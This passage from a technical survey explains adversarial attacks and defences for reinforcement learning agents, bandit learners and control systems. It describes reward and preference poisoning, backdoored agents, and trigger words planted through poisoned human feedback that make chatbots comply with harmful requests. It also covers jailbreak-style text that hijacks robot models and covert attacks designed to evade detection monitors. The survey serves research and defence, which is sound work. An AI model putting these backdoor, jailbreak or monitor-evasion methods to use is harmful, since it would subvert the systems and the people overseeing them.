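The robust agents lost 32% to 72% of their ordinary reward. The three-state example suggests that some loss is unavoidable, but in that example the attacker can swap states that require different actions. If every allowed false state has the same best action as the true one, an optimal policy still picks that action under attack, so the best ordinary policy is also the best robust one. Li and colleagues argue that most practical tasks meet this condition. Training may still not find that policy, a limitation that also applies to the similar argument about well-separated pictures.

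They attribute the loss to the training process. Gradient methods stop where no small change to the policy helps. A very strong attacker creates many such stopping points, because a slightly better plan earns nothing until the agent can also carry it out under attack. Their method adjusts the attacker's strength during training, and they report that it consistently beats training against the strongest attacker.

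The earlier results support this explanation. The agents with memory, the penalty and a learned attacker lost at most 14% of their ordinary reward, and the Hopper agent lost none. The two sets of experiments used different attacks and training settings, so the comparison is rough, but robustness does not seem to require losses of 32% to 72%.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, also vary the attacker's strength. They describe a robot that has to cross a narrow bridge. On open ground it can recover from a badly falsified observation, but on the bridge the same attack makes crossing impossible, and the robot learns nothing useful from falling off. Their training attacker must therefore leave a share α of the possible reward within reach:

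value achievable under the attack ≥ worst value + α × (normal value − worst value)

The worst value is the most an agent could earn against an unrestricted attacker. If the worst value is 0 and the normal value is 10, an attacker with α = 0.3 must leave the agent a way to earn at least 3. A learned network estimates how strong an attack can be in each situation.

The choice of α also affects how cautious the agent becomes. Suppose the bridge is worth 10 normally and 0 under the worst attack, while a detour is worth 8 and 4. If the attacker lowers each value as far as the rule permits, then with α = 0.3 the bridge is worth 3 and the detour 5.2, so the agent learns to take the detour. With α = 0.8 the values are 8 and 7.2, so it learns to cross the bridge. Schott and colleagues report that intermediate values of α preserved ordinary performance and made agents more robust over a wide range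 of attack strengths than training at a fixed strength did.

### Certificates for actions and total reward

The verification methods for classifiers can also prove that no perturbation within a given budget will change a policy's action. Zhang and colleagues did this for their penalised Atari agents in 2020. With a budget of 1/255, they certified every action in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. The RoadRunner agent scored about 44,700 under a 50-step PGD attack, no lower than its score without an attack, so many of its uncertified actions may also have been safe.

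If every action is certified, the game proceeds as it would without an attack, so the total reward is guaranteed. A single uncertified action removes this guarantee, because it can lead to states that nobody has checked. In a game of 1,000 steps, a certification rate of 98.4% leaves 16 uncertified actions. If two actions were possible at each of those steps, there would be 65,536 possible games, even before counting any new uncertified actions in them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a certified total reward was impossible for most tasks.

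Later work found ways around this, which Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, review. One method, CROP, searches through the possible changes of action systematically. Another, by Kumar and colleagues in 2021, applies randomised smoothing to the whole run. The agent adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to each observation. If its total reward reaches some threshold in a share p of noisy runs, then under attack it still does so in a share of at least

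Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and ε limits the l2 norm of all the attacker's changes over the run taken together. The formula is the same as for a classifier, but the proof is harder because this attacker can watch the agent's reactions before choosing the next change. Kumar and colleagues showed that, for the purpose of the bound, this gives him no advantage over an attacker who spends the whole budget on one number in the first observation.

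With σ = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed share is 78%. But the budget covers the whole run. Spread evenly over 1,000 steps, it allows an l2 change of only about 0.003 per observation, so the guarantee weakens as the run gets longer.

Li, Panda and Xiang certify a measure that penalises unreliable results as well as low averages:

(1/β) ln E[exp(βX)], with β below 0

where X is the total reward. Suppose one policy earns 100 or 0 with equal probability and another always earns 40. The first has the higher average, but with β = −0.1 its score is 6.9, while the second scores 40. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than ordinary ones, especially for large perturbation budgets. Too much risk aversion lowered the bounds again, because the agents became overly conservative.

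### Changing the meaning of an observation

All these budgets keep false observations numerically close to the true ones. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that recent defences look strong because such small changes barely alter what a picture means. Even a budget of 15/255 does not change where pedestrians appear in a driving simulator, so purification with a diffusion model can recover something close to the original scene.

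Sun and colleagues' attack, SHIFT, trains an image generator on normal runs, then uses it to produce realistic frames that follow from the previous ones but lead the agent to take a bad action. One version removes the pedestrians from a crossing and keeps the rest of the scene. Another replaces the scene with a consistent imaginary trip in which the car has already passed the crossing. Both make the agent drive on. Sun and colleagues report that the attack broke all known defences and cut total reward by more than half in various environments.

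The second version is a particular problem for agents with memory, because the false observations agree with one another. Certificates don't apply either, since the changes are far outside their budgets. But the attacker in these experiments is very powerful. He knows the policy and the defence, sees the true state in real time and can replace the whole picture. A second sensor that he doesn't control, such as a radar, could reveal a pedestrian missing from the picture.

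### Opponents that exploit a policy

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for attacks on these agents: observations, the environment, rewards, actions and policies. An attacker in the same environment as the agent can act on that environment without falsifying anything, by playing as an opponent whose actions the victim sees accurately. Such an opponent is called an adversarial policy.

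Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced attacks through an opponent's behavior in *Adversarial Policies* (2020), using simulated humanoids that wrestle, take penalty kicks or try to run past each other. They froze a trained policy, the victim, and used reinforcement learning to train an opponent that was rewarded only for beating it. The opponents often won without playing the game normally. In the running game, the opponent lay on the ground in strange positions, and the victim fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the opponent's position from the victim, the victim won easily, so seeing the opponent's posture had caused its failures.

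Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent facing a fixed opponent who acts in the world has an ordinary Markov decision process, whereas an agent facing falsified observations has to work out which ones are false. Retraining against a known opponent is therefore comparatively easy, but the attacker can then train a new opponent.

The clearest test of this is in the board game Go. The humanoids were far from perfect players, but KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays much better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent searched ahead as Go programs usually do, but used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It won nearly all its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

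The opponent won by exploiting a weakness in KataGo rather than by playing Go well. It let KataGo form a ring of connected stones around a small group, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones, and it lost so many at once that it lost the game. Letting KataGo search longer before each move reduced the weakness but did not remove it. The attack also worked on other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

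Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had added positions from the attack to its training. For the second, the researchers alternated several times between training an attacker and retraining KataGo against it. For the third, they trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's. Some of these defences worked against the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat each of the three programs in most games. Most of the effective new attacks were again variations on the surrounded ring.

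Go should be a favourable case for the defender, since the rules are fixed, the attacker can make only legal moves, and a program can generate as many training games as its developers' computing budget allows. The results show that very high average strength doesn't imply good play in the worst case. A certificate of robustness to altered observations would not have helped, because every board position KataGo received was accurate.

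### Robot models that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models control robots from a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf". Many divide each direction of movement into a fixed set of intervals and choose one interval per direction at every step. An attacker can therefore treat each choice as a classification and use the same gradient methods as for image networks.

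In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Taowen Wang and colleagues (2024) optimised small coloured patches that, when in the camera's view, made robot arms fail at simulated tasks they could otherwise complete. A robot can often correct one wrong movement when the next picture arrives, but a patch that stays in view can cause the same error at every step.

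An attacker can also alter the instruction given to a robot. In *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*, Eliot Jones and colleagues (2025) adapted methods that make chatbots ignore their restrictions, and found text that could make a model output almost any movement the attacker chose. The attacker adds this text to the instruction once, at the start of the task, and its effect often lasts for many steps, whereas the attacker in Lin's luring experiments had to alter a new frame for every action.

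## Attacks on bandit and reinforcement learners during training, from 2018

The attacks on trained policies leave the policy itself unchanged, but an attacker who can falsify rewards while an agent is still learning can make it learn the wrong policy. Researchers first worked out how much falsification this takes for bandit learners, which are simpler to analyze because they have no changing state.

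### Lowering the rewards of every other arm

Two standard bandit algorithms differ in how they keep exploring. The ε-greedy algorithm pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far, except in a small and shrinking share of rounds, when it picks an arm at random. The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) pulls the arm with the highest value of

average reward + 3σ√(ln t / N)

where t is the round, N is the number of times it has pulled the arm and σ measures the noise in the rewards. The second term is a bonus for rarely tried arms. It grows slowly while an arm is idle, so UCB eventually returns to every arm.

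In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) studied an attacker who sees which arm the learner pulls and the resulting reward, and can change that reward before the learner sees it. The attacker wants the learner to pull an inferior target arm in all but o(T) of T rounds, so the share of rounds spent on other arms shrinks to zero as T grows.

An attacker who knew every arm's average reward could easily make the learner favor a target arm. He would lower the rewards from each other arm enough to make that arm worse than the target on average, so the target would appear to be the best arm. A good learner pulls inferior arms only about log T times in T rounds, and the attacker would change rewards only on those pulls. If he raised the target's rewards instead, he would have to change the reward in almost every round.

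The attacker in the study doesn't know the averages, so he estimates them from the rewards he sees. Whenever UCB pulls another arm, he lowers the reward just enough that

the arm's average ≤ the target's average − 2β − Δ₀

where β is the margin of error in the target's average and Δ₀ is a gap of his choosing. The proof then takes three steps:

1. With high probability, the target's average never falls by more than 2β afterwards, so the other arm stays at least Δ₀ behind.
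2. UCB returns to that arm only when its bonus reaches Δ₀, that is, when 3σ√(ln t / N) ≥ Δ₀. Allowing for the first pulls, N can't exceed 2 + 9σ² ln T / Δ₀².
3. The average change per pull is at most the true gap between the arms plus Δ₀ and a margin of error, so the total cost is also of order log T.

Suppose arm A has an average reward of 1, the target B has an average of 0, and σ and Δ₀ are both 0.1. Over a million rounds, ln T is about 13.8, so the learner pulls A at most 126 times and B in every other round. The attacker changes the rewards by at most about 163 in total, and the learner loses nearly a million in reward. These limits hold with 95% probability. Over a trillion rounds, the limit on pulls of A would rise only to 250.

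The simulated attacks did better than the proven guarantees. In one run of 10 million rounds, UCB pulled the inferior arm in all but two rounds, whereas without an attack it pulled that arm 156 times. A large change near the start lowered the better arm's average reward so far that UCB did not return to it. Under attack, ε-greedy pulled the target arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without an attack.

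### Unknown algorithms and the minimum cost

Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, introduced an attack for an attacker who does not know the learner's algorithm. The attacker lowers each reward from a non-target arm by a cautious estimate of how much that arm's average reward exceeds the target's. Any learner whose regret is normally of order log T will then settle on the target, and the total change to the rewards is also of order log T. In experiments, this general attack changed rewards by much more in total than the attack tailored to UCB, but by only slightly more than the one tailored to ε-greedy.

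They also attacked learners that update in batches, such as a news website that collects clicks all day and updates overnight. The attacker sees the whole batch before changing it, so he can compute the smallest changes that will make the learner choose the target arm next. In 1,000 trials with five arms and 1,000 rounds of data, every attack succeeded. The changes were less than 10% of the size of the original rewards for ε-greedy, 2% for UCB and 5% for Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each arm at random and pulls the arm with the highest draw.

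The total change an attacker must make to the rewards depends on whether their size is limited. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, proved that an attacker who can report any number needs a total change of only about √(log T) against UCB, and can't succeed with much less. In the example above, the attacker could report A's first reward as a little below −1.1, and UCB would probably not try A again within a million rounds. Against ε-greedy, the total change must be of order log T, because the learner keeps exploring at random and the attacker has to falsify the rewards it gets.

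On a website that records clicks as 0 or 1, a reward of −1.1 would be invalid, so an attacker has to keep the altered rewards within the normal range. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proved that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, attacks on UCB over T rounds need a total change of order log T. Whatever rewards it receives, UCB pulls every arm at least ln(T/2) times once T is large enough, which is 14 times in a million rounds with two arms. An attacker with a much smaller budget can't lower the rewards enough on all of those pulls. Reporting a reward of 0 whenever the learner pulls any arm other than the target achieves this minimum.

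Some targets are impossible if the learner assumes a relationship between arms. A linear bandit learner models each arm's reward as a weighted sum of known features. If three arms have a single feature with values 1, 2 and 3, the learner's reward estimates lie on a straight line, so no false rewards can make the middle arm look strictly best. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021) studies which targets are possible, and *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies the same question for Markov decision processes with a linear structure.

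### Fake ratings instead of altered ones

A restaurant that wants to be recommended more often can't change genuine customers' ratings, but it can open fake accounts. Altered rewards may also be easy to detect. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) presents a detector and finds that it easily identifies the earlier attacks on ε-greedy and a standard version of UCB.

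Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, therefore studied an attacker who can only add records. Each fake record names an arm and gives a reward within the normal range. The learner treats it like any other record. The attacker waits until a rival arm has N genuine ratings, then adds m of the lowest possible rating:

m = N × (rival's average − desired average) / (desired average − lowest rating)

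If a rival has 100 ratings averaging 4.5 stars, an attacker needs 100 × 1/2.5 = 40 one-star ratings to lower the average to 3.5. The fake ratings also increase the rival's count, which shrinks its exploration bonus. Zeng and colleagues proved that the time before UCB returns to the rival grows exponentially with that count.

One experiment used ratings of ten films, with the least popular as the target. After a million rounds, UCB had chosen the target 99.68% of the time. The attacker waited for 346 genuine pulls of each of the other nine films, which accounts for nearly all the remaining rounds. The attack worked just as well when the attacker could add at most ten ratings per film at a time and had to pause between batches. The timing of the fake ratings mattered as much as their number. When the attacker added the same number at random times, UCB chose the target only 0.02% of the time.

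The learner in these tests had no filter for suspicious ratings. It also received genuine ratings only for the film it had chosen, whereas in practice people also rate things, such as restaurants, that no app recommended to them. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a steady flow of such ratings would dilute the fake ones, and that the attacker might then need a number of fake ratings proportional to T.

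The method also requires the lowest possible reward to be well below the target's average. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) studies learners that start with a log of past data. According to Zeng and colleagues, it shows that an attack can succeed even if the target's average is the lowest possible reward, so that no fake rating can push a rival's average below it.

In contextual bandits, the best arm depends on information about each user, so an attacker can also falsify that information. *Learning to Attack* (2026) presents a black-box attack that alters this information but not the rewards. With an attack budget of 200 over 5,000 rounds, the attack caused a regret of 673, and it was 2.8 times as effective as earlier attacks.

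### Learners that tolerate corruption

Thodoris Lykouris and colleagues published a defence the same year as the first attacks, in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018). They measured corruption by C, the sum over all rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward. Their algorithm runs several layers side by side, and the faster a layer learns, the easier it is to corrupt. The algorithm doesn't need C as an input, and its regret grows in proportion to C.

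That algorithm multiplies the ordinary regret by C. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, found one that only adds to it. With n arms, and leaving out logarithms, its regret is at most of order

nC + Σ 1/Δᵢ

where Δᵢ is the gap between arm i and the best arm. The algorithm, BARBAR, works in epochs that each last roughly four times as long as the previous one. In each epoch it pulls an arm in proportion to 1/(estimated gap)², so an arm that seems 0.1 worse than the best gets 25 times as many pulls as one that seems 0.5 worse. It never gives up on an arm, and it estimates the gaps using only the previous epoch's data. An attacker who ruins a good arm's reputation early on therefore has to do it again in a much longer epoch, at a higher cost.

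BARBAR's epoch lengths depend on the observed rewards, so an attacker has some influence over them. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) removes this weakness by making the epoch lengths independent of the rewards.

### Acting before or after the pull

BARBAR's regret should stay small if C is of order log T, while Liu and Shroff showed that a cost of order log T is enough to defeat any good learner. Both results are correct because their attackers have different information. In the attacks of Jun and of Liu and Shroff, the attacker sees which arm the learner has pulled before changing the reward. Lykouris and Gupta assume that the attacker fixes the changes to all the arms before the learner pulls one.

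Because BARBAR chooses arms at random, an attacker who must commit before seeing each pull has to change the rewards far more than one who sees the pull first. Suppose BARBAR pulls an arm 100 times in an epoch of 10,000 rounds, and the attacker wants to lower that arm's average reward by 0.5. If he sees each pull first, he changes 100 rewards by 0.5, for a total change of 50. If he has to commit first, he can't tell which rounds will count, so he must change the arm's reward in all 10,000 rounds, for a total of 5,000. UCB is deterministic, so an attacker who knows its history can predict the next pull, and committing first doesn't increase the total change he needs.

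*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) presents learners that can withstand an attacker who sees which arm is pulled before changing the reward. If the learner knows a limit C on the total change to the rewards, it can add C/N to the margin of error for an arm with N pulls. With C = 50, for example, an arm with 100 pulls gets an extra margin of 0.5, so the learner doesn't discard it too early. The added regret is of order nC, where n is the number of arms, and no algorithm can achieve a lower order.

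If the learner doesn't know C, there is a trade-off between low regret without an attack and robustness to attacks. Wang and colleagues, building on Zuo's work, state that if a learner's regret is R without an attack, an attacker with a budget of order R can make its regret grow in proportion to T. A small budget is therefore enough to attack a learner that does very well in safe conditions. Their algorithm has regret of order √T even without an attack, but it withstands budgets up to about √T. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and ln T is about 14.

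The table shows the budget an attacker needs to cause regret proportional to T, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a fixed number of arms:

| Learner | Attacker commits before the pull | Attacker sees the pull first |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | Order log T | Order log T |
| BARBAR | Order T | At most order log² T |
| Wang and colleagues, C unknown | At least order √T | Order √T |

The same limit appears in linear bandits. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) assumes an attacker who sees the chosen arm. When the learner doesn't know the total change to the rewards, the paper's algorithm tolerates a total below order √T.

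Which column applies depends on the system. Someone who intercepts records on their way to the learner sees which arm the learner pulled. A person who pays for fake clicks on an advertisement may have to commit to them before knowing when the website will show the advertisement.

A learner can also avoid the trade-off by verifying some rewards through a secure channel or an audit. Rangi and colleagues proved that about log T verified rewards are enough to restore regret of order log T, however much the attacker changes, and that fewer would not suffice. Where verification is possible, a learner running for a million rounds could therefore audit only a tiny share of them.

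### Poisoned logs and environments

In reinforcement learning, a false reward in one state can change the best action in another. Yuzhe Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, attacked learners that train on a fixed log of states, actions and rewards. One learner estimates the transition probabilities and rewards from the log, then computes the best policy. The attacker falsifies only the rewards:

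minimise the size of the changes, subject to Q(s, target action) ≥ Q(s, a) + margin for every state s and every other action a

where Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward for taking action a in state s and following the target policy afterwards. Since the transitions stay the same, Q is a linear function of the rewards. The attacker therefore has a convex problem, and standard software can find the cheapest attack.

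The other learner fits a linear system and its penalties to the log, then computes the linear quadratic regulator. In the earlier example, with A = 1.2, B = 1, Q = 0.56 and R = 1, the best gain was K = 0.7, which halves the deviation at every step. If the attacker rewrites the recorded penalties so that the learner infers Q = 0.02, the computed gain drops to 0.4 and the deviation shrinks by only 20% per step. False penalties have a limited effect here because, as long as the learner gets A and B right and infers a positive Q, the gain stays above about 0.37 and the deviation still shrinks by at least a sixth per step.

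Amin Rakhsha and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, also let the attacker change the transitions. For example, an attacker could make a corridor slippery while a delivery robot is training, so that it learns to take a longer route. The attacker looks for the smallest change to the environment that makes his target policy the best one. If he changes only the consequences of actions outside the target policy, he needs to intervene less and less often, as in a bandit problem, because a learner adopting that policy takes those actions less frequently.

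### Attacks that follow the learner's progress

A fixed set of false rewards can take an extremely long time to work, because the learner has to visit a state before it can learn the wrong action there. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Xuezhou Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which also depend on what the learner has learned so far. Under mild conditions, an adaptive attack can teach the learner the target policy in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states, while a fixed attack needs exponentially many.

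Suppose an agent starts at the left end of a corridor of 20 rooms, and an attacker wants it to learn to go left in every room. If the attacker rewards going left from the beginning, the agent stays near the left end. If the agent explores by going right 5% of the time, each room gets about 1/19 as many visits as the one before, so the agent practically never reaches the last room to learn anything there. An adaptive attacker, who changes the rewards as the agent learns, first rewards going right to bring the agent to the far end, then teaches it to go left in each room, from the last back to the first.

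Zhang and colleagues also found that no attack can succeed if the change to the reward at each step stays below a certain limit. A system that rejects implausible rewards can therefore be safe from these attacks if its tolerance is small enough.

### Backdoored agents

A poisoned policy behaves badly all the time, so its owner may notice, whereas a backdoored policy does so only when its trigger appears. *PNAct* (2025) assumes that the backdoor comes from an outside trainer or a downloaded policy, as with classifiers.

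TrojDRL, which Panagiota Kiourti and colleagues presented in 2019, adapted backdoor attacks on image classifiers to game-playing agents. The attacker adds a small patch to some of the frames the agent sees in training, then reports a high reward if the agent takes the target action in those frames and a low one if it doesn't. Kiourti and colleagues reported that poisoning as little as 0.025% of the training data could be enough to implant the backdoor. According to *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), BadRL later reduced the number of poisoned samples by targeting the states that matter most to training.

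Fixed false rewards can fail because an agent also takes future rewards into account. Suppose a car should brake at a crossing, and the attacker wants it to drive on when the trigger is present. Future rewards are worth 10 after braking and 2 after driving on. With a discount factor of 0.99 and false rewards of −1 for braking and +1 for driving on, braking is still worth 8.9, compared with about 3 for driving on.

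SleeperNets, which Ethan Rathbun and colleagues presented in 2024, solves this by having the attacker wait until a training run ends. The attacker can then see what the agent earned after each action and subtract it from the false reward. In the example, this cancels the future rewards, so braking becomes worth −1 and driving on becomes worth +1. In six test environments, agents poisoned this way took the target action almost every time the trigger appeared, with little loss of ordinary performance.

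Later attacks need less access to the training process or none at all:

- *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) plants a backdoor through the simulator without changing any rewards. In one video, a simulated car starts to stop at an intersection, then sees the trigger, drives on and hits another car.
- *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* uses printed triggers and tests them on a real wheeled robot, where it reports better results than earlier attacks.
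- *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) writes the backdoor directly into the weights of a finished policy, so inspecting the training data would reveal nothing.

A trigger can be a sequence of actions over several steps rather than a visible mark. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence for deployed agents, also covers triggers of this kind. In a game, an opponent could activate such a backdoor with an unusual series of legal moves.

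### Poisoned human preferences

Developers often train chatbots on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score r. The usual model is

probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If 18 of 20 people prefer an honest answer to a misleading one, the score difference that best fits their votes is ln(18/2) = 2.2 in favour of the honest answer. If an attacker adds 30 false votes for the misleading answer, the difference becomes ln(18/32) = −0.6, and training favours the misleading answer. The attacker needs fewer false votes for prompts that contain a trigger, because those prompts have no genuine votes to outweigh.

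Bandit researchers had studied learners that receive only comparisons between pairs of arms. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), which concerns training on a fixed set of human preferences, cites this work and the other bandit attacks as background.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr used false preferences to plant a trigger word that makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests. The backdoors rarely survived the whole training process if the attacker poisoned less than about 5% of the comparisons. Souly and colleagues planted a simpler backdoor with 250 documents, a much smaller share of the training data. Rando and Tramèr's attack may need a larger share because false preferences change only the scores of answers and never show the chatbot what to write.

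## Attacks on feedback controllers, from 2009

Control engineers studied falsified measurements several years before researchers attacked neural networks. In 2009 one group showed how to mislead the computers that monitor a power grid, and another showed how an attacker can hide damage by replaying old sensor readings. This work developed separately from research on classifiers, and researchers began to combine the two only after 2018.

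### False data injection in power grids

A grid's control centre calculates the state x, a list of the voltage angles at the grid's nodes, from meter readings z of the power flows. A common linear approximation is z = Hx + e, where e is the meter error and the matrix H depends on the grid's layout and the impedances of its lines. The grid has more meters than state variables, so the centre looks for the best fit. If all the meters are equally accurate, this is

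x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz

The centre then calculates the residual ‖z − Hx̂‖, which measures how much the readings differ from the values implied by the estimate. It raises an alarm if the residual exceeds a threshold, because a faulty meter's reading will usually be inconsistent with the others.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that an attacker can get past this check. He picks any error c and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

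(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is ‖z + Hc − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖, the same as before.

For example, suppose two meters measure a single state variable, with H = (1, 2). To shift the estimate by c = 0.1, the attacker adds 0.1 to the first reading and 0.2 to the second:

| | Readings | Estimate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.02 and 1.97 | 0.992 | 0.031 |
| Both readings changed | 1.12 and 2.17 | 1.092 | 0.031 |
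| Only the first reading changed | 1.12 and 1.97 | 1.012 | 0.121 |

The attacker needs to know H and control enough meters. Power companies usually keep the configuration of their grids secret, but Liu and colleagues point out that a commercial mapping system covered every power plant, major substation and high-voltage line in North America. *Partial grid false data injection attacks against state estimation* (Margossian, Sayed and colleagues, 2019) showed that knowing one section of the grid can be enough.

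In a grid with m meters and n state variables, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can mount an undetectable attack. A well-chosen set can be much smaller, because each reading depends on only a few state variables. In a standard test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, an attacker could usually shift one chosen variable by a chosen amount by controlling 10 meters. An attacker who did not need a specific error could succeed with 4.

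These requirements are demanding for an ordinary criminal, but Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, in *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*, cite the Stuxnet worm as evidence that some attackers have the motivation and resources to attack control systems. Another limitation is that Liu and colleagues tested only the linear approximation. Real power flows are nonlinear, so an attack calculated from H would not cancel exactly in a nonlinear estimator, and a large one might leave a noticeable residual.

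Protecting some of the meters can make the attack impossible. In the example, if the attacker can't change the second reading, then 2c must be 0, so c is 0. In general, the attack fails if the protected meters alone are enough to determine the whole state. Otherwise, some nonzero error c leaves all their readings unchanged, and an attacker who controls the other meters can inject it. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* finds that protecting a set of basic measurements is necessary and sufficient. In the 300-node grid, this would mean protecting 299 meters, about 27% of the total. Independent measurements of some state variables can also help.

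A defender with fewer protected meters can look for physically implausible estimates. *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2023) treats the state as a signal on the grid's network and uses filters to detect abrupt differences between neighbouring nodes. In simulations, including the locations of the secured sensors raised the probability of detection by up to 30% at the same false alarm rate.

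### Replay attacks and watermarks

In a replay attack, the attacker records sensor readings while a plant is running normally, then feeds the recording to the controller while sending harmful commands to the plant. This works against, for example, the controller described earlier in this report, which halves the deviation at every step. The plant's state follows xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ + wₜ, where uₜ = −0.7xₜ is the command and wₜ is random noise with a variance of 1. A monitor predicts each reading from the previous reading and the command, then checks whether the prediction errors look like ordinary noise. The recorded readings came from the same plant under the same control rule, so their errors do look ordinary, except perhaps for one jump when the replay starts.

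Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli analysed replay attacks in 2009 and proposed adding a small random signal dₜ, now usually called a watermark, to each command. Only the controller knows the watermark's values. A replayed recording contains the plant's response to old values instead of the latest ones. If the watermark has a variance of σ², a replay raises the variance of the prediction error in the example from 1 to 1 + 2σ². A chi-squared test, which adds up the squared errors, can detect the increase.

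The watermark disturbs the plant even when nobody is attacking. With σ = 0.5, the average control penalty rises from 1.4 to 2.0, but a replay raises the variance to 1.5, which a monitor could detect in roughly a hundred readings. With σ = 0.2, the penalty rises only to 1.5, but detection takes a few thousand readings. Liu, Yan and colleagues, in *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, looked for the best compromise between detection and control performance, including for plants whose parameters are unknown. *Secure networked control systems against replay attacks without injecting authentication noise* (2015) proposes a method that avoids the disturbance by looking for signs of a replay in the frequency spectrum of signals sent over a noisy channel.

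A watermark is also much less useful against an attacker who learns how the plant behaves. *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* (Rubio-Hernan, De Cicco and Garcia-Alfaro, 2016) found that Mo and Sinopoli's detector catches attackers who only eavesdrop but misses those who also infer the system's model. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems* proposes a more robust watermark against attackers who know the system and can read some of its signals in real time.

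### When an attack is undetectable

In a covert attack, an attacker who knows the plant exactly and can alter both its commands and its readings can defeat any watermark. Suppose he adds 0.1 to every command in the example. He calculates the effect ξ of this interference using ξₜ₊₁ = 1.2ξₜ + 0.1 and subtracts it from each reading. The controller receives exactly the readings it would have received without the attack, including the correct response to the watermark. It therefore does nothing to correct the error, which grows to 18.7 after 20 steps.

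*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) gives general conditions under which such attacks are possible. It assumes a linear system and an attacker who knows the system's parameters and its full state at all times. An attack is undetectable if the readings it produces could also have come from the unattacked system with a different starting state. Because the system is linear, its responses to the attack and to the watermark add together, so the attacker doesn't need to know the watermark. For the same reason, random noise doesn't rule out these attacks.

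The alarm in the power-grid example compares readings taken at the same moment. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that this kind of check can't detect any attack that changes only the physical state, because the readings still agree with one another. A monitor that also uses the system's dynamics is much harder to fool. An undetectable attack then exists only if there are a number s, a nonzero state x and an attack g such that

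sx = Ax + Bg and 0 = Cx + Dg

where C relates the state to the readings, and B and D here describe how the attacker can affect the state and the readings. Control engineers call s an invariant zero. If the system is in state x and the attacker applies g, the readings stay at zero while the state is multiplied by s. He can then repeat the attack at s times the size.

Consider a system with a measured quantity p and a hidden quantity q:

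pₜ₊₁ = 0.5pₜ + qₜ + aₜ and qₜ₊₁ = 0.5qₜ − 0.7aₜ

Without an attack, p and q both return to zero. The attacker can change only the command aₜ, not the sensor. This system has an invariant zero of 1.2. If it starts at rest and the attacker applies aₜ = −0.001 × 1.2ᵗ, the reading of p never moves by more than 0.001, which any realistic noise would hide. After 50 steps, q has reached 9.1.

If the coefficient 0.7 were 0.3, the zero would be 0.8, and the undetectable attack would fade instead of growing. A trustworthy sensor on q would remove the zero. A plant's designer can therefore look for zeros that let undetectable attacks grow and place sensors to remove them.

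Pasqualetti and colleagues used their conditions to design an attack that destabilises a small power system and another that steals water from the reservoir of a simulated network. They also found that identifying the compromised components is harder than detecting the attack. Attacks on two different sets of k components can produce the same readings exactly when some undetectable attack uses at most 2k components. Checking this directly means testing every set of 2k components, which soon becomes impractical for a large system.

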